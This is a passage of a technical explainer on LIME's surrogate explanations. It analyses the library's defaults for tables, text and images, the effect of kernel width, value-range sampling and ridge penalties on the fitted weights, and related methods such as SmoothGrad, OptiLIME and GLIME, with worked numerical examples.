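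In the two-word example, R² rises steadily as the kernel narrows, mainly because the empty text, which the surrogate gets badly wrong, loses almost all its weight. At ν = 0.48, that weight is about 0.01. Choosing the explanation with the highest R² would therefore always select the narrowest kernel. R² has to be interpreted together with the weights used to compute it, and a value of 0.95 under one kernel is not evidence against an explanation with a value of 0.74 under another.

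### Defaults in the released library

The LIME library has changed little in recent years. In May 2025, a software directory listed the last change to its repository as 25 July 2024. Another directory counted about 217,000 downloads in one month, so LIME's default settings still determine many explanations. The table combines LIME's reference documentation with its code, as displayed on uithub, which shows a repository's files as one text.

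| Setting | Text | Tables | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| How each sample arises | Delete a random number of words | Draw every feature afresh | Keep each patch with probability one half |
| Distance | Cosine, times 100 | Euclidean | Cosine |
| Kernel width ν | 25 | 0.75 × √(number of columns) | 0.25 |
| Units in the explanation | 10 | 10 | All |
| Final fit | Ridge, penalty 1 | Ridge, penalty 1 | Ridge, penalty 1 |

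#### Tables

The library differs most from the paper in how it samples tabular data. LIME is meant to sample around the instance, but the option that does this for numerical features is off by default, and the library instead draws samples using statistics of the training data. According to a tutorial for the library on nbviewer, it computes the mean, standard deviation and quartiles of each numerical column, and the frequency of each value in each categorical column.

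Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe the default procedure for numerical features in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. The library divides each feature's values into quartiles, so each range holds a quarter of the training data. For every feature of every sample, it picks one of the four ranges with equal probability, then draws a number from a clipped normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the training values in that range.

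The exact values of the instance therefore don't affect the sampling. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that any two instances whose values fall into the same ranges lead to the same sampling scheme. In the parabola example, both features follow standard normal distributions, whose quartiles lie at about -0.67, 0 and 0.67, so the instance (1, 2) and the point (2, 0.7) are both in the top range for each feature. Apart from random noise, LIME gives them the same weights, even though the log-odds are 4 at the first point, a confident positive, and -13.2 at the second, a near-certain negative.

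The library also draws each feature separately. Garreau and von Luxburg note that two features may be highly correlated in the training data but not in the samples. For example, age and years of employment are correlated among loan applicants, but LIME can generate a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The classifier's predictions for such people still affect the linear model's weights.

Other software generates the altered data differently, so a reader who learns only that an explanation "used LIME" does not know which procedure produced it. The documentation for ELI5, a library with its own version of LIME, describes generating this data as the main issue with the method. For data other than text, ELI5 offers kernel density estimation, which places a narrow probability distribution around each training example and samples from these distributions, so combinations of values that never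 occur together stay rare. Garreau and von Luxburg mention two R packages, one that builds value ranges for each instance separately and one that uses no ranges.

The default kernel does little to make up for the broad sampling. With value ranges, the squared distance is simply the number of features whose range differs from the instance's. If all d features differ, the documented width of 0.75√d gives the sample a weight of exp(-d/(1.125d)), or 0.41, whatever the number of features. The furthest possible sample thus counts for 41% as much as one in the instance's own ranges. (Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as √(0.75d), which would make it 51%.)

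#### Text and images

For text and images, the library uses the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors. The distance between a vector of ones and a vector in which only a fraction u of the ones remain is 1 - √u. For text, the library multiplies this distance by 100 and uses a width of 25, which gives the same kernel as a width of 0.25 without the multiplication.

A sample's weight then depends on the share of units it keeps. The weight is 0.98 for a text that keeps 90% of its words, 0.50 for one that keeps half, and 0.02 for one that keeps a tenth. In a 200-word review, a version that has lost 20 words counts almost as much as the original. The weights a and a² from the two-word example do not apply either, because they assume straight-line distance.

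The paper's sampling rule makes small and large changes to the input about equally common. The library follows this rule for text but not for images. For an image with 100 patches, about 96% of the samples keep between 40 and 60 patches, and the weights of those samples range only from 0.34 to 0.67. The first sample is always the original image, but random draws will almost never keep as many as 90 patches.

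#### Choosing the units

The library keeps K-LASSO only as an option. By default, if the user asks for six units or fewer, the library adds them one at a time, each time choosing the unit that raises the weighted R² the most. If the user asks for more than six, it fits all the units at once, keeps those with the largest absolute weights, and refits the surrogate with only those.

Dropping units from the linear model changes the weights of those that remain. LIME first picks how many words to delete from each sample, so a sample missing one word is probably missing several, and the weights of the words kept in the model include part of the effects of those left out. Suppose the score for a 30-word text is an exact sum of word effects, with ten words adding 0.03 each and twenty adding 0.02 each. With the default kernel and K = 10, each of the ten strongest words would get a weight of nearly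 0.06, about double its true effect. An analyst who wants a short list can avoid this by fitting all the units and displaying only the largest weights.

#### Ridge regression

Ridge regression adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the loss, which pulls the weights towards zero. The library sets the multiple to 1. Garreau and von Luxburg tested the effect of this penalty by explaining a linear model 100 times with 5,000 samples and a wide kernel. The results with a multiple of 1 were indistinguishable from those of ordinary least squares, and the weights shrank visibly only when the multiple reached 1,000. They explain that the loss is a sum over thousands of samples, so a small penalty has little effect. They also warn that narrow kernels bring most of the sample weights close to zero, so the penalty can matter.

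The penalty does matter for the text "not good", and the library's defaults can give a result far from the calculation by hand. The library deletes at least one word in every sample after the first, so the unaltered text appears once among 5,000 samples. About 1,250 samples contain only "good", about 1,250 contain only "not", and 2,500 are empty. The samples for each single word have a total weight of about 630, compared with 1 for the full text and 0.8 for all the empty samples together.

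The surrogate therefore fits the difference between "good" alone (0.9) and "not" alone (0.3) very precisely but captures almost nothing about their combined effect. The code's formulas give coefficients of about 0.19 for "good" and -0.41 for "not". Without the ridge penalty, they would be 0.07 and -0.53. With the default settings, the surrogate predicts 0.49 for "not good", the text being explained, while the classifier gives 0.1. The weighted R² is still above 0.99 because the two single-word texts have almost all the weight and the surrogate fits them almost perfectly.

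A two-word text is an extreme case. In longer texts, many samples lack only a few words, so the surrogate has more evidence about how the classifier behaves near the original. An analyst can easily check any explanation for the same failure by looking at R² and the surrogate's prediction for the instance. The library computes both, but its standard display shows only the classifier's probabilities and the weights. The analyst can read R² from the explanation object, and in verbose mode the library prints the surrogate's prediction beside the classifier's score.

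## What the fitted weights measure

LIME usually fits its surrogate to a random sample of altered inputs, so the weights vary slightly between runs. As the sample grows, the weights converge to fixed values that depend on the classifier, the sampling method and the kernel. These values have a simple meaning in two cases. If the analyst samples numeric feature values around the instance and fits a slope for each feature, each weight is an average gradient. If the surrogate records only whether each feature falls in the same range as the instance's value, each weight is the difference between two average scores.

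### An average gradient

Take a single feature and draw samples x from a normal distribution with mean x0 and standard deviation s, all with equal weight. With many samples, the least-squares slope is the covariance of x and the score f(x), divided by s². The density φ of this distribution has a convenient derivative, φ'(x) = -(x - x0)φ(x)/s². The covariance is therefore

∫ (x - x0) f(x) φ(x) dx = -s² ∫ f(x) φ'(x) dx = s² ∫ f'(x) φ(x) dx.

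The last step is integration by parts, which leaves no boundary term because φ falls to zero faster than f grows. Dividing by s² gives the average of f'(x) over the samples, a result called Stein's identity. If the analyst samples several features independently, the identity holds for each one, so the fitted weights are the gradient averaged over the neighbourhood.

Suppose the score is x³ and the instance is at 1, where the slope is 3. The average of 3x² over the samples is 3(1 + s²), so the fitted slope is 3.03 for s = 0.1 and 6 for s = 1. The value 6 is a correct average, but it is twice the slope at the instance. In the parabola example, the log-odds weights stay at (-8, 4) for every s, as they did for every step size in the five-query fit.

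Multiplying a normal density with variance s² by the kernel exp(-distance²/(2ν²)) gives another normal density, up to a constant. If both are centred on the instance, the weighted fit still averages the gradient, but over a narrower normal distribution with variance s²ν²/(s² + ν²). With s = ν = 1, the variance is 0.5 and the slope fitted to x³ is 4.5.

If the analyst turns the value ranges off but leaves the sampling centred on the training mean μ, the weighted samples are centred at

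(ν²μ + s²x0)/(ν² + s²),

which lies between the training mean and the instance. With ν = s, that is the halfway point, so in the parabola example x1 would get a weight of -4 instead of -8. The surrogate then gives the average gradient around a point that nobody asked about.

### The same answer from SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad is a method for explaining neural networks. It adds random noise to an input many times, computes the gradient at each noisy copy and averages the results, because the gradient at a single point can fluctuate sharply. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove that SmoothGrad and a continuous variant of LIME have the same expected explanation when both use the same normal distribution. (They call the variant C-LIME, but it is unrelated to the method of that name in MExGen.) For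 samples x with covariance matrix Σ, both methods approach

Σ⁻¹ cov(x, f(x)),

and the features may be correlated in the sampling. The proof obtains this expression for the regression by minimising the squared error, and for SmoothGrad by Stein's identity.

This result lets an analyst who can only query a classifier estimate its averaged gradient. But it covers only a simplified version of LIME, in which Agarwal and colleagues sample around the instance, weight every sample equally, and neither group feature values into ranges nor limit the number of features. The result does not apply to LIME's default treatment of tabular data.

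They also work out the effect of a ridge penalty. If the features are independent with variance s², the penalty multiplies every weight by s²/(s² + λ), where λ is the penalty per sample, so the ranking of the features stays the same. The library's penalty of 1, spread over 5,000 equally weighted samples, gives λ = 0.0002. This has no visible effect at s = 1, but at s = 0.01 it shrinks the weights to a third of their size.

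The theorem holds only if the score has no jumps, a condition its wording omits. A decision tree that outputs 0 below x = 0 and 1 above it has a gradient of zero everywhere except at the jump, so SmoothGrad returns zero. A regression on samples centred at 0 with s = 1 gives a slope of 0.40. The two methods therefore disagree about any random forest, and the surrogate is more informative.

To test the theorem, Agarwal and colleagues trained small neural networks on three datasets: simulated points in two clusters, financial records of Polish companies labelled by bankruptcy, and online shopping sessions labelled by purchase. They explained every test instance with both methods, using noise of variance 1, and measured the distance between the two explanations. The distance shrank as the number of samples grew, and about 100 samples were enough for close agreement on all three datasets. The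 datasets had at most 15 numerical features, so the result is weak evidence about how many samples an image would need.

Averaging also limits how fast an explanation can change as the instance moves. If the gradient's length never exceeds G, moving the instance by a distance t changes the explanation by at most Gt/s. Agarwal and colleagues give half this bound, Gt/(2s), because of a factor of 2 error in their proof. For the score |x| with s = 1, moving the instance from 0 to 0.1 raises the average slope from 0 to 0.08, which is more than their bound of 0.05. The corrected bound still supports their conclusion that the guarantee weakens when the score is steep or the neighbourhood is narrow.

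### With value ranges, a difference between two averages

LIME's default surrogate for tables cannot fit a slope, because its inputs record only whether each feature lies in the instance's range. Garreau and von Luxburg derive what it fits instead, for any score that is bounded over the training range. With p ranges per feature, a very wide kernel and many samples, the weight of feature j approaches

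p/(p-1) × (average score when feature j is in the instance's range - overall average score).

The factor p/(p-1) has a simple origin. A fraction 1/p of the samples fall in the instance's range for feature j, so the overall average is already partly made up of them. Taking them out of the comparison turns the formula into

average score inside the range - average score outside it.

With p = 2, this is the formula Garreau and Mardaoui found for image patches, where "inside" means the patch is shown. It also reproduces the unweighted fit for "not good". The two texts with "good" have an average score of 0.5 and the two without it average 0.4, and the difference of 0.1 equals the weight of "good".

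For a kernel of any width, Garreau and von Luxburg define c = 1/p + (1 - 1/p)exp(-1/(2ν²)). Their formula can then take the form

pc/(pc-1) × (weighted average inside the range - overall weighted average),

where 1/(pc) is the share of the total sample weight that falls inside the range. This again equals the weighted average inside minus the weighted average outside. The calculation relies on two features of the default code: it samples each feature independently, and its kernel is a product of one factor per feature. Knowing whether one feature is in range therefore gives no information about the others, and the regression can treat each feature separately.

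The theorem assumes that there is no ridge penalty and that every value of the instance lies between the smallest and largest training values. It does not apply to an applicant whose income is higher than any in the training data, although that may be the kind of case that needs an explanation.

### A linear score whose weight vanishes

A linear score is the easiest case for an explanation method because its coefficients already show how it works. Suppose the score rises by a for each unit of a feature, the training values are spread evenly from -10 to 10, and the instance has the value 1. The feature's overall average is 0, so the feature's weight is a × p/(p-1) times the average value in the instance's range.

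| Number of ranges p | Range containing 1 | Average value in it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 10 | 5 | 10a |
| 3 | -3.33 to 3.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 to 5 | 2.5 | 3.33a |
| 5 | -2 to 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 to 3.33 | 1.67 | 2a |
| 10 | 0 to 2 | 1 | 1.11a |

The weight is 3.33a with four ranges, the library's default, but exactly zero with five, however large a is. With five, the surrogate compares samples in the middle range, which runs from -2 to 2, with samples in the other four. The middle range has an average of 0, and so do the other four together, because the two above it balance the two below. A straight line therefore has the same average in both groups.

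Garreau and von Luxburg showed this with a linear model of ten features, each uniform on [-10, 10]. They explained the same instance 100 times with four ranges and 100 times with five. With five ranges, all ten weights were close to zero, as their formula predicted. They consider this a flaw, because changing the ranges should not erase a feature that matters. An analyst would probably see five ranges as a small refinement of four, and the explanation contains no sign of the problem.

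The same arithmetic shows why a weight can have the opposite sign from the slope. With four ranges, a value of 0.1 has a weight of 3.33a and a value of -0.1 has a weight of -3.33a, because a range border lies between them. If a loan score falls as debt rises, an applicant with little debt gets a positive weight for debt. The weight is sensible as a comparison with other applicants, but a reader who takes it for a slope will conclude that more debt would raise the score.

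The sizes of the weights are also hard to compare across features. Suppose two features each have slope 1 and are uniform on [-10, 10]. If an instance has values 1 and 6 for these features, their weights are 3.33 and 10. The classifier responds equally to a small change in either feature, so the difference in weight comes entirely from where the instance lies in the data.

The surrogate does not even reproduce the linear score. In a table with this one feature and four ranges, it predicts the range average, 2.5a, for an instance whose score is a (leaving out any constant term). *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which applies LIME to networks for judging image authenticity, argues that the coefficients cannot be treated as explanations when the surrogate approximates the model poorly. This rule is sound for anyone who wants to understand the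 score at the instance. But the formula for the weights holds however poor the fit is, so a badly fitting surrogate still gives a correct difference between averages, although that difference may have little to do with the instance.

### How the kernel can switch off a feature

In an earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) found another way for a feature of a linear model to disappear from the explanation. They explained the score 10x1 - 10x2 in a table with ten features, using four ranges and 10,000 samples per run. At ν = 1, x1 had a weight of about 11.4, x2 had about -4.1, and the eight unused features had weights near zero. The surrogate had the right features and signs, but x1 appeared nearly three times as important as x2, although their slopes have the same magnitude. When they reduced ν to 0.53, the weight of x2 fell to zero but that of x1 did not.

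The formula also reduces to a difference between averages. For a linear score, a feature's weight is its slope times the difference between its weighted average value inside the instance's range and outside it. At ν = 1, that difference must have been about 1.14 for x1 and 0.41 for x2.

In this analysis the sampling is centred on the training mean μ, and the kernel uses the distance between actual values. Changing ν therefore moves the centre of the weighted samples towards or away from the instance. If the centre coincides with the midpoint m of the instance's range, the samples outside the range balance on either side and the gap is zero. This happens when

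ν² = σ²(x0 - m)/(m - μ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the training data and x0 is the instance's value for that feature. The right-hand side must be positive, so the instance has to lie further from the training mean than the midpoint of its range does.

A feature with a standard normal distribution and a value of 0.5 meets this condition. Its quartile range runs from 0 to 0.674, with a midpoint of 0.337, and its weight is zero at ν = 0.69. If its slope is 10, the formula gives it a weight of 1.3 at ν = 1 and -1.9 at ν = 0.4. The narrower kernel should make the explanation more local, but it gives the wrong sign for the slope of a linear model. This happens because 0.5 is near the top of its range, so the nearby samples outside the range mostly have higher values and higher scores. For about 24% of such a feature's values, the weight is zero at some kernel width.

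Garreau and von Luxburg summarise their theorem as showing that the weights are proportional to the partial derivatives of the score. This is true of each feature separately, but the multiplier differs between features and can be zero or negative, so they advise against attaching much importance to the sizes of the weights. They also tested the formula on a non-linear model, a kernel regressor trained on Boston house prices with 13 features. At a kernel width of ν = 1, the weights roughly matched those predicted from the model's estimated partial derivatives. The test used one dataset and one kernel width, so it is limited support for extending a theorem about linear scores to non-linear models.

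### Why the default code behaves differently

The 2020 result and the later analysis of the default code disagree about ν because they assume different sampling and different kernels.

| | Earlier analysis | Later analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Value ranges | Exact quantiles of a normal distribution | Any ranges |
| Sampling within a range | Pieces of one normal distribution | A separate mean and spread for each range |
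| Distance | Between the actual values | Number of features in a different range |
| Score | Linear | Any bounded score |
| Effect of ν on a linear score | Can change the sign of a weight or remove it | None |

The last row follows from how the default kernel measures distance. The kernel counts only mismatched ranges, so all samples outside the range get the same reduction in weight for that feature, whether they are just beyond the border or at the far end of the data. Changing ν changes the size of this reduction but not the average outside the range, which still weights the other p - 1 ranges equally. If the score is linear, the other features add the same amount to the averages inside and outside the range, so the difference between them doesn't depend on ν.

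The argument works for any score that is a sum of functions of single features. In the default code, the kernel width ν can therefore affect the limiting weights only if features interact, as the two words in "not good" do. When Garreau and von Luxburg explained a kernel regressor trained on wine data, the weight of one feature changed sign as ν varied. But no choice of ν can undo the cancellation that occurs with five ranges.

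They also state that all the weights go to zero as ν goes to zero. This conflicts with their formula for linear scores, which does not contain ν. The weights did approach zero in their experiment, but the more likely cause is the ridge penalty, which dominates the fit when the kernel is very narrow.

### Unused features and sums of models

By the formula, a feature that the classifier ignores has a weight of zero, because the classifier's average score is the same inside and outside the instance's range for that feature. Garreau and von Luxburg proved this for any bounded score and checked it on a wine-quality model that did not use the last six features. All six had weights of zero, apart from sampling noise. An analyst who finds a clearly non-zero weight for a patient's ID number can therefore infer that the classifier uses the ID number, provided there are enough samples and the surrogate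 includes all the features.

The guarantee that an unused feature gets zero weight depends on sampling the features independently, which also produces unrealistic samples, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in one job. If age and years of employment were correlated in the samples, the average score within a range of ages would partly reflect employment. Because the regression uses only the ranges, it can fail to separate the two fully and leave some of the effect of employment in the weight for age. More realistic samples can therefore give an unused feature a nonzero weight.

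A feature with a weight of zero may still matter to the classifier. The cancellation with five ranges is one example. Another is a score that depends only on whether two features have the same sign. If both features are symmetric around zero, averaging over either feature removes the other's effect, so both weights are zero when the kernel is wide.

Explanations for tabular data also add up across models, as they do for text and images. A random forest averages the outputs of its trees, so the weights fitted to the forest are the averages of the weights fitted to its trees, apart from sampling noise and the effect of the penalty. A theorist can therefore study each tree, or each leaf, separately and add up the results.

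It also follows that small changes to the classifier's scores cannot change the explanation much. If two classifiers' scores always differ by at most 0.01, the averages also differ by at most 0.01, and the weights by at most 0.02. Garreau and von Luxburg prove a looser bound of this kind. The gradient has no such bound, because small, rapid fluctuations in the score can make it point in almost any direction.

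### Weights for a region where nothing changes

A decision tree divides the input space into rectangles and gives every point in a rectangle the same score. Since LIME's explanation of a sum of functions is the sum of their explanations, it is enough to know how LIME explains a score that is 1 in one rectangle and 0 elsewhere.

Suppose two features, x1 and x2, are both uniform on [-10, 10] and each is divided into four ranges. The score is 1 if both features are between 0 and 5, and 0 otherwise. For an instance that scores 1, a wide kernel gives each feature a weight of 0.25, because a quarter of the samples with x1 in range also have x2 in range, and no sample with x1 out of range scores 1.

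If the instance moves to (2, -8), the score is 0 and stays 0 for a long way in every direction. The value of x1 is still between 0 and 5, so its weight stays at 0.25. The weight of x2 becomes -0.083, because the average score is 0 inside the instance's x2 range and one twelfth outside it. An analyst would conclude from these weights that x1 supports the class, although changing x1 alone cannot affect the score at this point.

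Garreau and von Luxburg found the same artefact when they trained a regression tree on a function with a single bump. They explained one instance near the bump and two that were far from it but had values of the first feature, x1, within the bump's range. In all three explanations, x1 had a large weight. A smooth Gaussian bump produced the same pattern, so the jumps in a tree's score don't cause it. The pattern occurs because the surrogate averages over the entire range of x2, including the part where x1 does matter, and the default kernel hardly discounts those distant samples.

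They expect such alignments to be less common in high dimensions, and they suggest using a distance that depends on the actual values as well as the ranges. High dimensions help only if each rectangle is bounded in many features. If a shallow tree uses only two of fifty features to define a leaf, the other forty-eight drop out of the calculation and x1 keeps its weight of 0.25. A distance based on actual values would reduce the influence of a faraway bump, but the earlier analysis used such a distance, and the kernel width could still give zero weight to a feature that a linear model used.

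## Setting the size and shape of the neighbourhood

When a surrogate is built on value ranges, the kernel width ν affects the limiting weights only where features interact. When slopes are fitted to the raw values instead, the width matters even without interactions, because it determines the region over which the surrogate averages the gradient. A wide neighbourhood mixes regions in which the classifier behaves differently, while a narrow one leaves few samples with any weight. In *LIME and Neighborhood*, Kopper considers this choice particularly critical for tabular data.

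### One curve fitted at six widths

The parabola example gives exact numbers for both problems. Draw samples from the data distribution, in which x1 and x2 are standard normal, and weight them by their distance from the instance (1, 2). In x1, the weighted samples follow a normal distribution with mean m = 1/(1+ν²) and variance v = ν²/(1+ν²). The gradient of the log-odds is (-8x1, 4), so the fitted slopes are

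-8/(1+ν²) for x1, and 4 for x2.

The surrogate cannot follow the curvature, which limits the fit to

R² = (1 + 4m²)/(1 + 4m² + 2v).

The remaining cost is the loss of usable samples, which the effective sample size measures:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective number of samples is roughly the number of equally weighted samples that would give an equally precise average. For example, four samples with weights of 1, 1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an effective number of 2.4.

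| Kernel width ν | Slope on x1 | Slope on x2 | R² | Effective samples of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | -7.92 | 4 | 0.996 | 8 |
| 0.25 | -7.53 | 4 | 0.97 | 58 |
| 0.5 | -6.40 | 4 | 0.90 | 304 |
| 1 | -4.00 | 4 | 0.67 | 1,630 |
| 1.06 (default rule, ν² = 1.125) | -3.76 | 4 | 0.64 | 1,830 |
| No weighting | 0 | 4 | 0.33 | 5,000 |

The surrogate ranks x1 above x2, as the gradient at the instance does, when the width ν is below 1, but the ranking reverses when ν is above 1. LIME's default width for a table with two columns is slightly above 1.

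At ν = 0.1 the slopes are almost exactly right, but only about two of the 5,000 samples lie within 0.1 of the instance. That is enough for this classifier, because its outputs contain no random error and the parabola is nearly straight over such a short distance. The fitted slope on x1 would usually be within a few tenths of -7.92. But the library's ridge penalty of 1 would shrink both slopes to about 4% of their size, or roughly -0.3 and 0.2, because the samples have a total weight of only about 4.

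Extra features also reduce the effective sample size, because the fractions kept after weighting multiply across independent features. Suppose an instance lies one standard deviation from the mean in each of ten features. At ν = 0.5, each feature keeps about 42% of the effective samples, and 5,000 × 0.42¹⁰ is less than 1. A single sample then dominates a regression with eleven coefficients.

Garreau and von Luxburg derive a similar limit from theory. When ν is below 1, the number of samples required by their guarantee for LIME's default method grows polynomially with the number of features, which makes the guarantee hard to use beyond about ten features. They recommend a large width and find the default satisfactory. Following this advice makes the linear model's weights more precise but less local, since they also note that weighting the samples has almost no effect once the width is large.

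### How local the default is

LIME's default kernel width for a table with d columns is 0.75√d. At this width, even a sample that falls outside the instance's value range in every column keeps 41% of the maximum weight. In a table with ten columns, the 5,000 samples have an effective sample size of about 4,920, so the kernel weights them almost equally.

The default kernel width for tables is 0.75√d, where d is the number of columns, as the code in Hugging Face's *lime tabular*, a hosted copy of the library's file for tables, shows. Laugel and colleagues state the same rule, but Garreau and von Luxburg give √(0.75d). Software built on LIME can have a different default. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_tabular* wraps the LIME explainer and lists a width of 25 for tables. If the wrapper passes that value on, a sample that differs in all ten features of a ten-column table has a weight of 0.99.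 An analyst who reports a kernel width should therefore take both the width and the formula that uses it from the code that ran.

Because the default kernel width grows with the number of columns, irrelevant columns change the explanation of relevant ones. If we add eight columns that the classifier ignores to the parabola example, with the value ranges still off, the default ν² rises from 1.125 to 5.625. The slope on x1 then flattens from -3.76 to -1.21, even though the classifier and the two original features are unchanged. One reason to let the width grow with d is that the wider kernel keeps about 3,660 effective samples (for an instance one standard deviation from the mean in every feature), but it does this by relying on samples further from the instance.

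### How much the width matters in practice

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, tested how the kernel width affects LIME's explanations on German credit data with 1,000 applicants and 20 features. They trained a random forest on 80% of the applicants and explained its predictions for the rest, first setting the width to the median distance between pairs of applicants, a common rule of thumb, and then to half that distance. Halving the width changed the sign of 20% of the LIME coefficients, and many others changed greatly in size.

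A careful analyst might choose either width. For 20 independent, standardised features, the median distance would be about 6.3 and half of it about 3.1, while LIME's default is 3.4. Amoukou and Brunel describe no repeat at an unchanged width, so some of the sign changes may only be sampling noise in coefficients close to zero. Still, an applicant who reads that a feature counted against them cannot tell whether its sign would stay the same at another reasonable width.

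Amoukou and Brunel also applied LIME to a function that equals 2x2 when x6 is zero or negative and 5x4 when x6 is positive. They report non-zero coefficients for x1 and x3, and conclude that LIME gives weight to features that do not matter locally. But this function does not use x1 or x3 anywhere. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the weights of unused features are zero in the limit, so the non-zero values are probably sampling noise.

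The feature x4 illustrates the point better. At an instance with x6 = -1, only x2 affects the output. With six independent standard normal features, the value ranges off and the default width, 40% of the sample weight falls where x6 is positive. The fitted slope is then 1.99 for x4 and 1.21 for x2, so the irrelevant feature appears more important. At ν = 0.5, the slopes are 0.18 and 1.93. Narrowing the kernel solves this problem, provided there are enough samples near the instance.

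Laugel and colleagues checked on real data whether a better width is enough. They measured how well the surrogate's predictions matched the classifier's labels in a small ball around each instance, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Dataset | LIME, default width | LIME, width tuned for the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Half-moons (artificial) | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Credit | 0.67 | 0.70 |
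| News | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Tuning clearly helped on the half-moons dataset, which has two features, but hardly helped on the other four datasets. Sampling around the decision boundary instead of the instance raised the scores much more than tuning did.

### Choosing the width from a target fit

In the parabola example, R² is always highest for the narrowest kernel, so maximising it would leave almost no effective samples. *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) instead lets the analyst choose an acceptable R² and looks for the widest kernel that still reaches it. Among the widths that fit well enough, the widest should give the most repeatable weights. With a target of 0.9, the parabola example would get a width of just under 0.5, a slope of about -6.4 and some 300 effective samples.

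OptiLIME scores each width so that the score is highest when R² equals the target. The score is R² when R² is below the target, and the target minus the excess when R² is above it. With a target of 0.9, a width that gives an R² of 0.95 scores 0.85, the same as a width that gives 0.85. An optimiser tries some widths at random and then concentrates on the promising ones. In their one-feature demonstration, Visani and colleagues used 20 random widths followed by 40 refinements. If each fit drew 5,000 new samples, this would take 300,000 queries for one explanation. An analyst could avoid most of these queries by reusing one set of samples, because changing the width changes only the samples' weights.

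The method assumes that R² falls steadily as the kernel widens. Visani and colleagues support this with Taylor's theorem and with a test on a polynomial fitted to 20 points, where R² fell and the coefficients became more repeatable as the kernel widened. But the assumption fails at a peak of the score. The slope there is zero, so the surrogate's R² falls towards zero as the kernel narrows. Taylor's theorem also requires a smooth score, which tree ensembles don't have.

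OptiLIME's medical case study explained boosted trees that predicted the risk of death over 20 years from 79 features, with a target R² of 0.9 for the local linear model. One more year of age added 3.56 points to the predicted risk for a 65-year-old, compared with 0.79 for a 49-year-old. The difference makes medical sense, but some of it may come from the kernel widths. OptiLIME chose a wider kernel for the older person, so the two slopes are averages over neighbourhoods of different sizes.

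Visani and colleagues also argue for removing the ridge penalty. Statisticians use it to control noise in the data, but a classifier's outputs for the perturbation sample contain no noise. The penalty can still shrink the coefficients, as the calculation above at ν = 0.1 shows. Without the penalty, though, a regression with few samples and many features may have no unique solution, so it becomes more important to check the effective sample size.

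### Drawing the samples where the weight is

Most of the waste at narrow widths comes from querying the classifier on samples that the kernel then discards. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) builds the weights into the sampling instead. It draws each sample z with probability proportional to π(z)P(z), where π(z) is the kernel weight and P(z) is the original sampling probability, and then weights all samples equally. Both methods converge to the same explanation as the number of samples grows, but GLIME needs far fewer queries. For the parabola at ν = 0.1, all 5,000 samples would count, compared with 8 under LIME's scheme, and the slope would still tend to -7.92.

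For images, this scheme keeps each patch with probability 1/(1 + exp(-1/σ²)), where σ is the kernel width. Tan and colleagues prove that it converges exponentially faster than LIME when the regression has a penalty. To show why the scheme is needed, they ran LIME twice on the same photograph, using 16,384 samples each time and changing only the random seed. The overlap between the two explanations was below 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

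They argue that LIME is unstable because its weights are far too small. In an image with 20 patches and σ = 0.25, a sample with half its patches filled has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. But this calculation uses the library's kernel width with straight-line distance. The library uses cosine distance for images, which gives the same sample a weight of 0.50. Their explanation is therefore correct for the formula in the paper, but it does not account for any instability under the library's default settings.

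Sampling from the weighted distribution cannot make up for a width that is too small. At σ = 0.25, GLIME's formula would fill about one patch in nine million, so 5,000 samples of an image with 20 patches would probably include no altered images. The surrogate would have nothing to learn from, and repeated explanations would agree only because they were all empty. At σ = 1, the formula fills about five of the 20 patches on average, so the samples are informative.

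Tan and colleagues go further by letting the analyst replace P. LIME's image samples are all mixtures of the photograph and its fill, so they lie on only one side of the instance. With a black fill and half the patches removed, they are also far from the instance, at a distance of about 0.7 times the length of the image vector. A normal distribution centred on the instance avoids both problems. In the parabola example, it gives x1 a slope of -8 at every width, since the slope in the table shrank only because the samples' centre moved towards the training mean. This version has a different limit from LIME, so it produces a new explanation rather than just computing the old one faster.

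### Samples that could not occur

The neighbourhood's shape also matters. LIME samples each feature separately and, unless features are divided into value ranges, measures distance the same way in every direction. If two features are closely related, both choices lead LIME to treat impossible combinations of their values as ordinary neighbours. The classifier's predictions on these unrealistic samples may not reflect how it behaves on real inputs.

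Suppose two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.9. In real data, they differ by more than 1.34 in only 0.3% of cases. If LIME samples them independently, they differ by that much in about 34% of samples. About a third of the queries therefore use inputs that almost never appeared in the training data, so the data did little to constrain the classifier's output for them.

Euclidean distance also doesn't account for the correlation. The points (1, 1) and (1, -1) are both 1.41 from the origin, so the kernel gives them equal weight. The Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for the correlation, puts them at 1.03 and 4.47. Using it would stretch the neighbourhood along the direction in which real inputs vary most.

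More realistic samples preserve the correlations between features, so the regression has less evidence about the effect of each feature alone. If two features have a correlation of 0.9, it needs about five times as many samples to estimate each slope as precisely as it would if they were independent. An analyst who wants to know how the classifier's formula responds to one feature may reasonably prefer independent samples. Those samples are harder to justify if the question is what the classifier does with real applicants, because some of them describe applicants who could not exist.

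LIME's normal distributions can also miss inputs that do occur. Garreau and von Luxburg give the example of finance, where values many standard deviations from the mean are more common than a normal distribution predicts.

As the number of features grows, random samples tend to lie far from the instance and at similar distances from it. For example, with 100 independent standard normal features and an instance one standard deviation from the mean in each, the distances average about 14, and nearly all fall between 12 and 16. The default kernel width then weights the samples almost equally, while a narrow width gives nearly all the weight to the closest sample, even though it is also far away.

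### Learning the neighbourhood from data

Several methods use real examples to decide which inputs count as close. DLIME, as *ABLE* describes it, groups the training data by hierarchical clustering and uses nearest neighbours to pick the examples for the fit. Because it draws no random samples, every example is real and the result is the same on every run. But Visani and colleagues warn that the surrogate may approximate the classifier badly where there are few training points.

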